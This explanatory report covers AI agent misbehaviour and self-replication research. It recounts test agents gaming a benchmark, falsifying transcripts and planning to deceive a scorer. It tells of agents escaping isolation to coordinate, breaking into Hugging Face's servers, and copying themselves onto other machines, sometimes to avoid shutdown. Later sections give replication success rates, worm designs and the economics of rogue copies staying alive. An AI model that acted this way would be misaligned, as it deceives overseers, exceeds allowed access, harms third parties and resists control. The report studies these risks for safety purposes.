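In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing organised an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and on about 1,300 transcripts of their work.

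OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model", and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a system they shared.

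OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. On the evening of July 8, one of them used the shared system to post a request for help, which started a message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had taken part. They exchanged questions, ideas for cheating, software tools, stolen passwords and thousands of files.

They also passed on unfinished work. About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it notes on the work so far. The second agent then handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the second agent. The project could therefore continue after the founder's budget ran out.

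Some of the group's experiments were impossible for an agent working alone. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot find out how the scoring works and then use what it learns. In the group, agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own results and left the findings on the board for the others. METR judges that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. It adds that without further experiments it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

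The agents also shared a false belief. After reading the test's published description, they concluded that a scoring program would check their transcripts for cheating. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks, but they held back from using this method because they thought the program would catch them. OpenAI used no such program, yet hundreds of agents spent days working on ways to deceive it, including research into tampering with their own transcripts.

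The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. On July 10 an agent found working passwords for the site, and on July 11, after another agent reproduced a way into the company's servers, hundreds switched to the attack. About 700 took part in all, including more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies in this way. If so, a tendency that seems rare when each agent works alone could appear in hundreds of copies at once.

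The apparent motive was to learn how the test was scored. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 were interested in the scorer. About 60 had this as their main motive, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' work. The system also found that 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

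The way the group ended shows how closely its members were linked. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including many of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but could not establish what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, and OpenAI later deactivated the research model. All the agents had depended on OpenAI's computers. Cutting off only their communication had been much less effective. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on July 6, after the agents' traffic caused an outage, but agents started on July 7 were communicating again within a day.

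The inquiry covered June 26 to July 13, but agents had used similar boards since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. One researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so it is unclear how much of the cooperation was spontaneous.

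The evidence also had gaps. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and about 7% of them contained entries the agents had falsified. The falsified entries found were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and may have made their coordination seem more impressive than it was.

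Similar caution applies to the agents' talk of helping "peers" and "the collective". An earlier study found models helping one another instead of following orders, and Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports the view that such apparent loyalty may imitate human social behaviour. Whether the loyalty was real or imitated would not have mattered much to Hugging Face, but it matters for predicting whether agents will cooperate in a different setting.

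### Copies that work against one another

Copies with the same weights can have different goals. Anthropic set three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Anthropic ran 120 trials of up to four hours with each model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials ended with one copy forcing the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of these one copy had first locked out the others.

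The agents in the Hugging Face incident also had different tasks, but a general way to cheat the test would have helped them all, whereas the three Claude copies could not all succeed. This suggests that copies are more likely to cooperate when their instructions are compatible. Someone who sets up 1,000 copies can easily give them the same aim, so the conflicts in Anthropic's experiment are little reassurance about deliberate misuse. They are a better reason to doubt that agents working for different owners would readily join forces.

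Training agents to succeed as a group does not reliably make them cooperate elsewhere either. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on collective rewards and then tested on a stag hunt. In this game, everyone gains most if all choose the risky option, "stag", but each player can take a smaller guaranteed payoff instead. During training, the share of agents choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the number of rounds in which the group coordinated fell from nearly three out of three to about one and a half.

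Even when agents do share a goal, a team may take less care than one agent would. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a set limit, but it could not do both. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of the five models, at three points. Safety tests of a single agent, or of a team on one task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team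 will behave on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. The teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but explained the gap on the news task less well. In the July incident, one agent reasoned similarly when it considered reporting some exposed passwords and concluded that this was not its task.

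Group chats and mutual review did not reliably bring a team's work back up to the safety standard of a single agent. Putting one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and giving the team a written safety specification worked most reliably. Clear responsibility can also make a team more effective at whatever its operator wants. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent told to prioritise the most valuable jobs, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the single agent that had acted for everyone. An operator with harmful aims could organise copies in the same way and leave out the safety specification.

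## How agents copy themselves onto new machines

Every agent in the Hugging Face incident depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them all off. An agent could survive such a shutdown by replicating, which means setting up a working copy of itself on another machine, if that machine belonged to someone else. Several groups have got agents to replicate in laboratories since 2024. In each experiment, however, the researchers supplied something that an agent acting alone would have had to find, such as a login, an easy target or a reason to spread. What they supplied largely determines how far a result applies outside the laboratory.

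### What a working copy needs

A copy of an agent needs its model, harness and instructions, either stored on the new machine or available over a network. Something must also start the model and connect it to the harness before the copy can act.

The machine needs enough memory to hold the weights while the model runs. Weights consist of parameters, the individual numbers that training adjusts, and the memory they take up, in bytes, is roughly

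number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Engineers often store each parameter with fewer bits to shrink a model, which lowers its quality to some degree. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a model with one billion parameters, at 4 bits each, on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. Multiplying the parameters by the bits gives 500 megabytes, but the file took up 768. The largest open-weight model that Air and colleagues tested has 122 billion parameters, and its weights fill about 119 gigabytes, or about one byte per parameter. Very few computers outside data centres could run it at a useful speed.

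Smaller models run on more machines but make more mistakes. Saxton gave the one-billion-parameter model three rules and a list of three household devices it could control. It followed the rules but tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening with one model is only an anecdote, but the trade-off is real and affects any replication that involves moving a model.

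### Own weights, another model's weights, or only text

An agent built on an open-weight model can copy its own weights if it can read the file that holds them. The copy has all of the original's abilities and needs no company's permission to run. In principle, it can make further copies just as well as the original could.

An agent built on a commercial model can't ordinarily copy that model onto a new machine, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. It can instead install an open-weight model there and give it a harness and instructions. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, by Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University, several early tests took this form. Google DeepMind and OpenAI tested whether agents could install Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and METR used an older one, GPT-J. The new agent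 is only as capable as the installed model, so a strong agent may produce a copy that is too weak to make another.

Other agents consist of little more than text. OpenClaw and similar personal-agent software store an agent's character, instructions and memories in small files, and the agent does its thinking by sending text over the internet to a model, often a commercial one. A "personality self-replicator" is an agent of this kind that spreads by copying its files. Such an agent can be defined in 50 kilobytes, while the weights of Air and colleagues' largest model take up 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the weights would take more than two and a half hours to transfer and the text a few thousandths of a second.

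Almost any rented server or home computer could host a personality self-replicator with the abilities of a leading commercial model, because the model itself runs on a company's servers. The agent would need an account with that company, and someone would have to pay for the tokens or steal access to them. Only a few companies offer models that are good at long tasks, so those companies could stop many copies at once if they recognised the accounts. That protection will weaken as open-weight models improve, because the agent's text files could then direct a model on a machine that no AI company controls. The agent might behave differently after switching models, since its character comes partly from the files and partly from the model.

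### Copying with a login supplied

*Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, the Fudan group's first report, published in December 2024, described agents built on two open-weight models. The agent using Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) replicated itself in 50% of trials, and the one using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) did so in 90%.

In 2025, Pan and colleagues extended the test to 32 models, with ten trials each. They defined replication as creating a running, separate copy with the same functionality, on a device "which it has access to". This definition leaves out the problem of gaining access. The agent received a short instruction to replicate itself, along with the address and login of a service that provides new machines. The new machine already had a data-centre graphics processor and basic software.

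The researchers gave the agent no procedure and left some necessary components off its list of required software, so it would have to notice what was missing and add it. A trial succeeded if the model and the harness were both running on the new machine and answered a greeting. Agents with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours, and the others had 40 minutes.

Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once. The two best, built on a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion, each succeeded in seven of ten trials. Another, built on a 14-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Agents typically began with a vague plan and filled in the details as they explored the machine. In one successful trial, the agent started with a three-item plan and took 32 rounds of thinking and acting to finish. General ability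 seemed to matter a great deal, since no model that scored below 39 on LiveBench, a public benchmark, succeeded.

Ten trials are too few to show that an agent can't succeed. An agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so some of the 21 agents that never succeeded may have been able to. The high scores are also imprecise, since seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 89%.

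The result appeared to conflict with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Between April 2024 and February 2025, both companies had reported that their own models, which ranked well above the Fudan models on public leaderboards, could complete only a few of the key steps. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' harnesses failed to bring out what the models could do, but say they cannot confirm this because the companies published too few details.

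DeepMind's and METR's tasks involved commercial cloud services, whereas the Fudan agents requested a machine from a simplified imitation of such a service on the researchers' own network. The safest conclusion is that by 2025, quite ordinary open-weight models could install a copy of themselves if someone else had arranged access to a machine.

Pan and colleagues also report that agents sometimes copied themselves even onto machines with missing software, restricted networks or too little disk space, and sometimes avoided shutdown when told to. In other cases, an agent found signs of a planned shutdown and copied itself without being told to, which is evidence about what agents tend to do as well as what they can do.

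### Breaking in before copying

None of the Fudan agents had to pay for a machine or break into one. *RepliBench*, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues, scores agents' ability to obtain resources separately from their ability to copy themselves. Air and colleagues, at the AI safety group Palisade Research, gave agents a single task that required both breaking into a machine and copying themselves.

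The agent started on one machine and had to take over another, which ran a website with one deliberate weakness and no defences. An intruder who exploited the weakness could find a login for the whole machine. The prompt included the target and instructions to break in, collect the login and set up a copy. For the open-weight models, it also included an instruction to hand the copying over to a second agent, because a record of both stages might be too long for the model to read at once. The agent had to find the weakness itself and work out how to transfer and start the model.

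The table covers seven of the ten models that Air and colleagues tested, leaving out three from OpenAI. The Claude agents could not reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B. The number at the end of each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Weights copied | Runs | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
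| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 | 36 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 37 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 36 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 47 | 30 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 31 | 25 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 48 | 28 | 16 |

All three versions of Claude Opus took control of the target almost every time, though the targets were easy to break into. The rise in their success rate from 6% to 81% therefore came from the copying stage, in which the agent had to move a very large file and get a model running on an unfamiliar machine.

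Air and colleagues found that failures during the copying stage usually happened because the agent had reached the limit on how much text its model could read, or because a transfer had timed out. They did not think these failures were typically caused by a lack of ability. Another attempt or a longer time limit can often fix such problems, so a persistent operator would probably succeed more often than these single runs suggest.

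The 81% for Opus 4.6 covers only the first generation. The agent it left running was Qwen3.5-122B, which replicated in only 19% of its own runs, so further spread would have depended on the weaker model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also installed Qwen3.5-122B and left a working copy in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. Air and colleagues used the commercial models mainly to estimate what open-weight models might do once they catch up.

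Qwen3.6-27B reached the same 33% (16 of 48 runs) using a single data-centre processor. It copied its own weights, so its copies should be as capable as the original. Air and colleagues add that a model this size is small enough for the best consumer graphics processors, which would make many more machines suitable as hosts.

These percentages exclude refusals. Counting refusals as failures lowers Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 33% to 27% and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7%. The lower figures are fairer for a casual user who asks once, but a determined attacker would get results closer to the higher ones, because anyone who holds a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

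### From one copy to a chain

In chain replication, a new copy makes another copy. Air and colleagues tested this mostly one step at a time. After a success, they saved the state of the newly occupied machine, restarted it as the attacker and gave it a target with a different weakness. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third.

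If each copy had only one attempt, all three steps would succeed in about one chain in a thousand. With ten independent attempts at each step, about one chain in four would succeed. A low success rate per attempt matters much less when a failed step can be retried, as with long tasks divided into checked stages. In practice, the attempts would not be fully independent, and ten failures on a guarded machine would probably attract attention.

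Air and colleagues also tested whether an agent could copy itself along a chain of four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, without their intervention. They gave a single prompt to an agent using Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine, and 2 hours and 41 minutes later, copies were running on the other three. Each new copy received the original prompt from its parent and attacked the next machine in line, and each target had a different weakness. The researchers stopped the chain there, although the last copy was ready to continue. Running all four machines for that long would cost less than $30 at the rental prices they quote.

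One successful chain shows that such chains are possible, but it is weak evidence of how often they happen. In a separate set of runs, the agents also had to launch the next attacker themselves instead of leaving that to the researchers' software. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in two of 32 runs, and Qwen3.6-35B in one of 16.

The agents in the chain also never had to search for a target, because Air and colleagues had configured every machine so that the next target always appeared under the same name. They believe the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is likely to be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable graphics processors, but they did not test this.

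They also concede that real websites usually have several layers of defence and rarely store a login for the whole machine where an intruder can find it. They answer that AI agents' hacking skills are improving independently, and that their contribution concerns the copying that follows a break-in. This is a reasonable defence of the copying results, but the success rates still don't show how well the agents would do against ordinary companies.

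The experiments also had no defenders. Air and colleagues argue that real defenders may be too slow, because each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. But that median covers intrusions in general, and an agent that moves more than 100 gigabytes and then runs a model should be easier to notice than an intruder reading email. Large transfers and busy graphics processors are normal, though, at companies that work with AI, which are the ones with the hardware the agent needs.

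Some agents also recognised that the weights were publicly available and downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from their parent's machine, although nobody had suggested this. A defender watching only for large transfers out of an infected machine would miss such a copy.

### A worm that shares its victims' processors

Air and colleagues' agents could copy themselves only to machines that were able to run the model. Guan and colleagues built a worm that could also copy itself to weaker machines. It spread through a network of servers, workstations and small connected devices. If a machine was too weak to run the model, the copy on it sent its prompts to an infected machine that had a graphics processor.

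In *Import AI 467*, an AI research newsletter, Clark calls the result a "self-sufficient virus". The attacker does not have to pay for the computing power the worm uses to plan its next move, because the victims' machines supply it. Each infected machine with a graphics processor adds capacity for this planning, and weaker machines give the worm more places to attack from and survive on. Defenders could exploit this dependence by cleaning the machines with graphics processors first. The remaining copies could then not work out new attacks unless one of them could still reach another suitable machine.

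The worm reached about 20 of the 33 machines on average, but this result is hard to compare with Air and colleagues' success rates. Guan and colleagues built a harness specifically for spreading and let the worm run for up to a week. Air and colleagues used harnesses they had not tuned for the task, and each run was a single attempt at one target. Much of the worm's success may therefore have come from its harness and from repeated attempts over a longer time. Neither study measured how often an agent would get into machines that nobody had prepared.

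### Running a model on television boxes

Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, asked whether a replicating agent needs powerful processors. In October 2026 they published tests of several separate parts of the problem, using cheap household devices or imitations of them.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a test in which researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about $825 and 60 gigabytes. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model's weights take up about 13 gigabytes, so no single box could hold them.

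The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. The smaller budget in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks was 10 million tokens, which would take nearly 10 months to write at that speed, though an agent reads many of its tokens and reading is usually faster. Such an agent could pursue a goal only very slowly, but slowness would be much less of an obstacle to its survival. The researchers assembled the boxes themselves, so the test does not show that an agent could take over 15 devices and combine them.

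Zhou and Freeman also tested whether an agent could set up a model on unfamiliar hardware. An agent built on a model with nine billion parameters succeeded on eight of the nine types of device they tried. An ordinary worm lacks this flexibility. However, the agent's own model would be too big for one of the television boxes, because nine billion parameters take up 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

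The researchers also let small models leave notes for later copies. The first generation managed to set up a model 45% of the time, and later generations did so up to 84% of the time. This improvement came from the notes, without any retraining. The notes might have helped less, or even misled later copies, if those copies had faced very different devices, just as a false belief about the scoring program spread among the agents in the Hugging Face incident. Even so, a test that always starts with a fresh agent would miss this kind of improvement.

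### Eight simulated devices

The test closest to full replication used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Zhou and Freeman placed a worm on one of them, with instructions to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Among open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, though with so few trials its true success rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

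The researchers had made the task easier. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), they removed some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that each simulated device had an entrance that required no login, and that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the devices were too small for it.

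The models that GLM-5.2 set up on the devices must therefore have been smaller, and the worm still needed the server to spread. In this respect it resembled a personality self-replicator, whose copies all rely on a model running elsewhere. Switching off the server would have stopped the worm from spreading further, but replication on household devices is worrying mainly because there would be no central server to switch off.

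Critics made several of these points within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the set-up to succeed. Nolan reports that Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that they could enter the target machines without a login. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register raised similar objections.

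Zhou and Freeman concede that their result is an upper bound on real-world success because the test required no login. The actual success rate depends on how many household devices are equally unprotected. Some are insecure, but the test did not measure how many.

Air and colleagues' experiments and the Fudan group's main test both instructed the agents to spread. This is a strong objection if the concern is an agent that decides to replicate by itself, but a weaker one if the concern is misuse, because a criminal would give an agent the same instruction.

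Kurtzer is strictly correct that the experiments did not demonstrate self-replication, since the model directing the worm never moved to a new machine. The researchers do not claim otherwise, and Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." They showed that several of the necessary parts work separately, which justifies attention but does not establish that the parts would work together on real devices. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

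### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman warn that replication on household devices may be only months away. They base this on a forecast that if small models (roughly 30 billion parameters or fewer) keep improving at their historical rate, one will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. The Dispute Index notes that they call this forecast a rough estimate.

Air and colleagues' results offer some independent evidence that models of a fixed size are improving rapidly. Excluding runs where the model refused, Qwen3.5-35B took full control of its target in 36% of runs, and its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, did so in 81%. The older model left no working copies in 25 runs, and the newer one left four in 31. But this is only one pair of models on one task.

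No small model had passed the eight-device test when the study appeared in October 2026. The forecast's deadline is December 31, so in early December it is too soon to say that the forecast has failed. For it to come true, a small model would have to complete the whole process in the same test about as reliably as GLM-5.2 did. In that test, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and the devices had no login. To replicate on household devices, a small model would also have to run on the devices it took over and get into ones that nobody had left open. Zhou and Freeman allow for a further delay of this kind, writing that small replicators "may be possible soon after" the forecast comes true.

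## When copies spread faster than they are removed

An agent that can copy itself onto other machines will not necessarily become common. People will shut down some copies, and others will crash or run out of money. The population grows only if copying outpaces these losses. Biologists use a simple model of births and deaths to study small populations, and the same model works for copies of an agent.

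### Births, removals and the reproduction number

Suppose that each copy makes b new working copies per day on average, and that copies disappear at a rate of d per copy per day, because someone removes them or because they stop working. A copy then lasts 1/d days on average and makes b/d new copies in that time. This average is the reproduction number:

R = b/d

The population tends to grow if R, the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed, is above 1 and to shrink if R is below 1. If each copy makes new ones at a rate of b = 0.15 a day and is removed at a rate of d = 0.10 a day, it lasts ten days on average and makes 1.5 new copies. The population then grows by about 5% a day (b − d) and doubles in about 14 days. R alone does not determine the speed of growth. If both rates were ten times as high, R would still be 1.5, but the population would double in about 1.4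 days.

Luck matters a great deal while the population is small, because the first copy may disappear before it has made a second. Let q be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The copy either disappears before it has made another, with probability d/(b + d), or makes another first, with probability b/(b + d). If it makes another, there are two lines of descent, and if they are independent, both die out with probability q². Therefore

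q = d/(b + d) + b/(b + d) × q²

When b exceeds d, the solution that applies is q = d/b. A population that starts with N independent copies dies out only if all N lines do, so

chance of dying out = (d/b)^N

In the example, a single copy's line dies out 67% of the time, but the lines of ten copies all die out only 1.7% of the time. An agent that escaped alone would probably disappear even though R is 1.5, while a criminal who released ten copies would almost certainly start a lasting population. Most failures come early, with about 61% of single-copy lines gone within 30 days. A line that survives that long has an 85% chance of lasting.

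If defenders raise d to 0.20, R falls to 0.75 and the population is certain to die out, no matter how many copies it starts with. But a population of 1,000 would typically take about four months to disappear and would make about 3,000 more copies in that time.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold. It discusses agents that pay for their own operation and can move or copy themselves, and argues that they can persist once new copies appear faster than anyone takes them down. This condition leaves out chance, which matters most for the first few copies.

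### When the copies share a weakness

Multiplying the chances together in this way is correct only if each copy's removal is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that all the copies use one cloud account, and that each day there is a 1% chance that the provider notices and closes it. The chance that the account is still open after 100 days is 0.99^100, or 37%. In the other 63% of cases, all the copies are gone, however many there were. Without this risk, ten copies would on average have grown to nearly 1,500 in the same period.

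A second account helps an agent persist more than another thousand copies on the first account. If the two accounts' providers act independently, the chance of losing both accounts within 100 days is 40%, and it is lower if the surviving copies can open a replacement. Copies that spread through the same software flaw are less likely to be lost together than copies on the same account, because repairing the flaw stops new infections but leaves existing copies running.

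Designers tend to build in shared weaknesses because they are convenient. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a system of rented servers that distribute freely licensed videos and pay their own rent in Bitcoin. Every 12 hours, fixed rules determine whether a server extends its lease, pays for a new server or, if its lease is about to end, sends its remaining money to another server. The system uses no language model. Each server checks the same code repository once a minute and runs any update it finds without verifying who wrote it. This let the developers fix a bug on every server at once, but anyone who took over the repository could stop them all just as easily. The servers also rent from one marketplace, and if a server whose lease is about to end can't find another server, it sends its money to one wallet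 belonging to the operator.

Dogariu and Pouwelse accept these risks in a prototype and plan to replace the update system with one in which users vote on changes. An agent could in principle find and remove such weaknesses, which a program that follows fixed rules cannot do.

### The money to make another copy

The copying rate b depends partly on skill and partly on money. Dogariu and Pouwelse tested their system in a simulation with realistic copies of the Bitcoin network and the server marketplace. In one run, they gave the first server €10,000 and no income. The population grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and all were gone by day 153. At €98 per server per month, the same money would have kept one server running for more than eight years. Copying without income makes a population harder to remove for a while, but it also makes the money run out sooner.

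In another run, the researchers gave the servers a made-up income of ten times the rent, partly because the simulated network lost about half of all payments. They paused this income whenever the number of servers reached 60. Over 510 simulated days, 268 new servers started and 190 stopped, with between 40 and 80 running most of the time. The run is evidence that the copying rules work when money is plentiful, but it didn't test whether distributing videos would pay the rent. Neither run included anyone trying to shut the servers down.

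Qu and colleagues give a break-even condition for an agent that has to earn its own money. Its expected income must cover the cost of running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that only breaks even can keep going but cannot pay for a new copy. For a population to last, each copy has to save enough to replace itself before it disappears.

For example, suppose a copy costs $24 a day to run and a new copy costs $120 to set up, including failed attempts and deposits lost on removal. If copies last ten days on average, each must earn $36 a day to bring R up to 1, which covers its running costs and leaves $12 a day towards a new copy. If defenders halve the average life to five days, each copy must earn $48 a day. Faster removal can therefore make an income that used to sustain the population too low to do so, even if defenders never reduce that income.

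Copying may also become faster without anyone intending it. Each new EternalSeedBox server inherited a slightly altered "caution" setting, which determined how much money it had to hold in reserve after paying for a copy. After the first 200 days, the less cautious half copied themselves about 50% faster while they had income, and they did not die faster when it stopped. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured the less cautious servers. The evidence is mixed, because on day 450 the most cautious group still made up 43% of the population, compared with 40% for the least cautious.

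### What agents have earned so far

Agents do well at running a simulated business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with suppliers who may try to cheat it and customers who demand refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, not counting the cost of the model. Models write 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year, which would cost $3,000 to $5,000 at the $50 per million implied by Willison's estimate for the Navier–Stokes run. After paying for that, GPT-6 Astra would still have had more than $10,000, although the text it reads costs extra.

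The results with real customers are much worse. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five online businesses. All 15 lost money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it did very little and sold nothing.

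Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales. Its businesses took in about $44 a day each, more than the $36 in the example above, but they spent so much on advertising that each lost about $63 a day. The test covered only the first three days of each business, when advertising has had little time to pay off. The rules also banned unsolicited messages to potential customers, which a rogue agent could send anyway. On the other hand, Andon Labs gave every business a bank account and a way to take card payments.

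A longer trial has not gone much better. Andon Labs put an agent named Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm, with human baristas doing the physical work. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in its first weeks the café had sales of $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Some of that went on set-up costs, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and kept forgetting earlier orders, which an Andon Labs employee attributed to the limit on how much text the model can read at once. Seven months after the opening, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days the tokens alone cost at least as much as the café took in.

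Real customers can also be hostile. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes an earlier AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after journalists persuaded the agent to give away its whole stock. At least one AI-run shop, Anthropic's, became profitable after the company reorganised it and put a second agent in charge of strategy, but the technology news site The Decoder judged that how it became profitable exposed deep flaws in the agents' autonomy. The shop also had human staff and a logistics partner, which an agent on its own would have to find and pay.

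An agent could sell its labour instead of running a shop. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have improved since then, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. But someone buying a cheap translation may accept lower quality than an employer would. Qu and colleagues also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

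They argue that an agent does not have to be good at business in general, since it could survive on one profitable niche or on occasional periods of profit. This is more plausible for software than for a company with staff, because a stopped copy is just a set of files that cost little to store until conditions improve, though something has to restart it. But every other user of the same model can serve the same niche, and most of them do not have to hide.

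### Getting past identity checks

Banks and many other companies check who their customers are, under rules known as "know your customer". In the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, one task required an agent to make a fake identity card and a matching selfie that would fool a simple version of such a check. All the models failed completely, and they often tried to draw the card with basic graphics code. But they were good at handling cryptocurrency and navigating the websites of companies that rent out computers, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money.

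The institute expected agents to do substantially better on the identity test, because better image generators had come out since it ran the tests, so it would be unwise to rely on that failure now. The recent business test suggests a different limit, an agent's unwillingness to lie. Faisal reports that Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. GPT-6.2 Astra would not even accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf.

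EternalSeedBox uses a marketplace that sells ordinary servers for Bitcoin through a software interface, and Qu and colleagues point out that some services that provide access to language models also accept cryptocurrency. An agent that consists of little more than text could therefore rent a cheap server and pay for a commercial model without a bank account, though it would first need to get the cryptocurrency.

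### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

An agent could get cryptocurrency by mining it, which means earning new coins by having a computer do calculations for the currency's network. Mining requires no customers or bank account. It is seldom profitable on rented processors, because the owners would mine themselves if it earned more than the rent. On stolen processors, the victim pays the bills, so anything the miner earns is profit.

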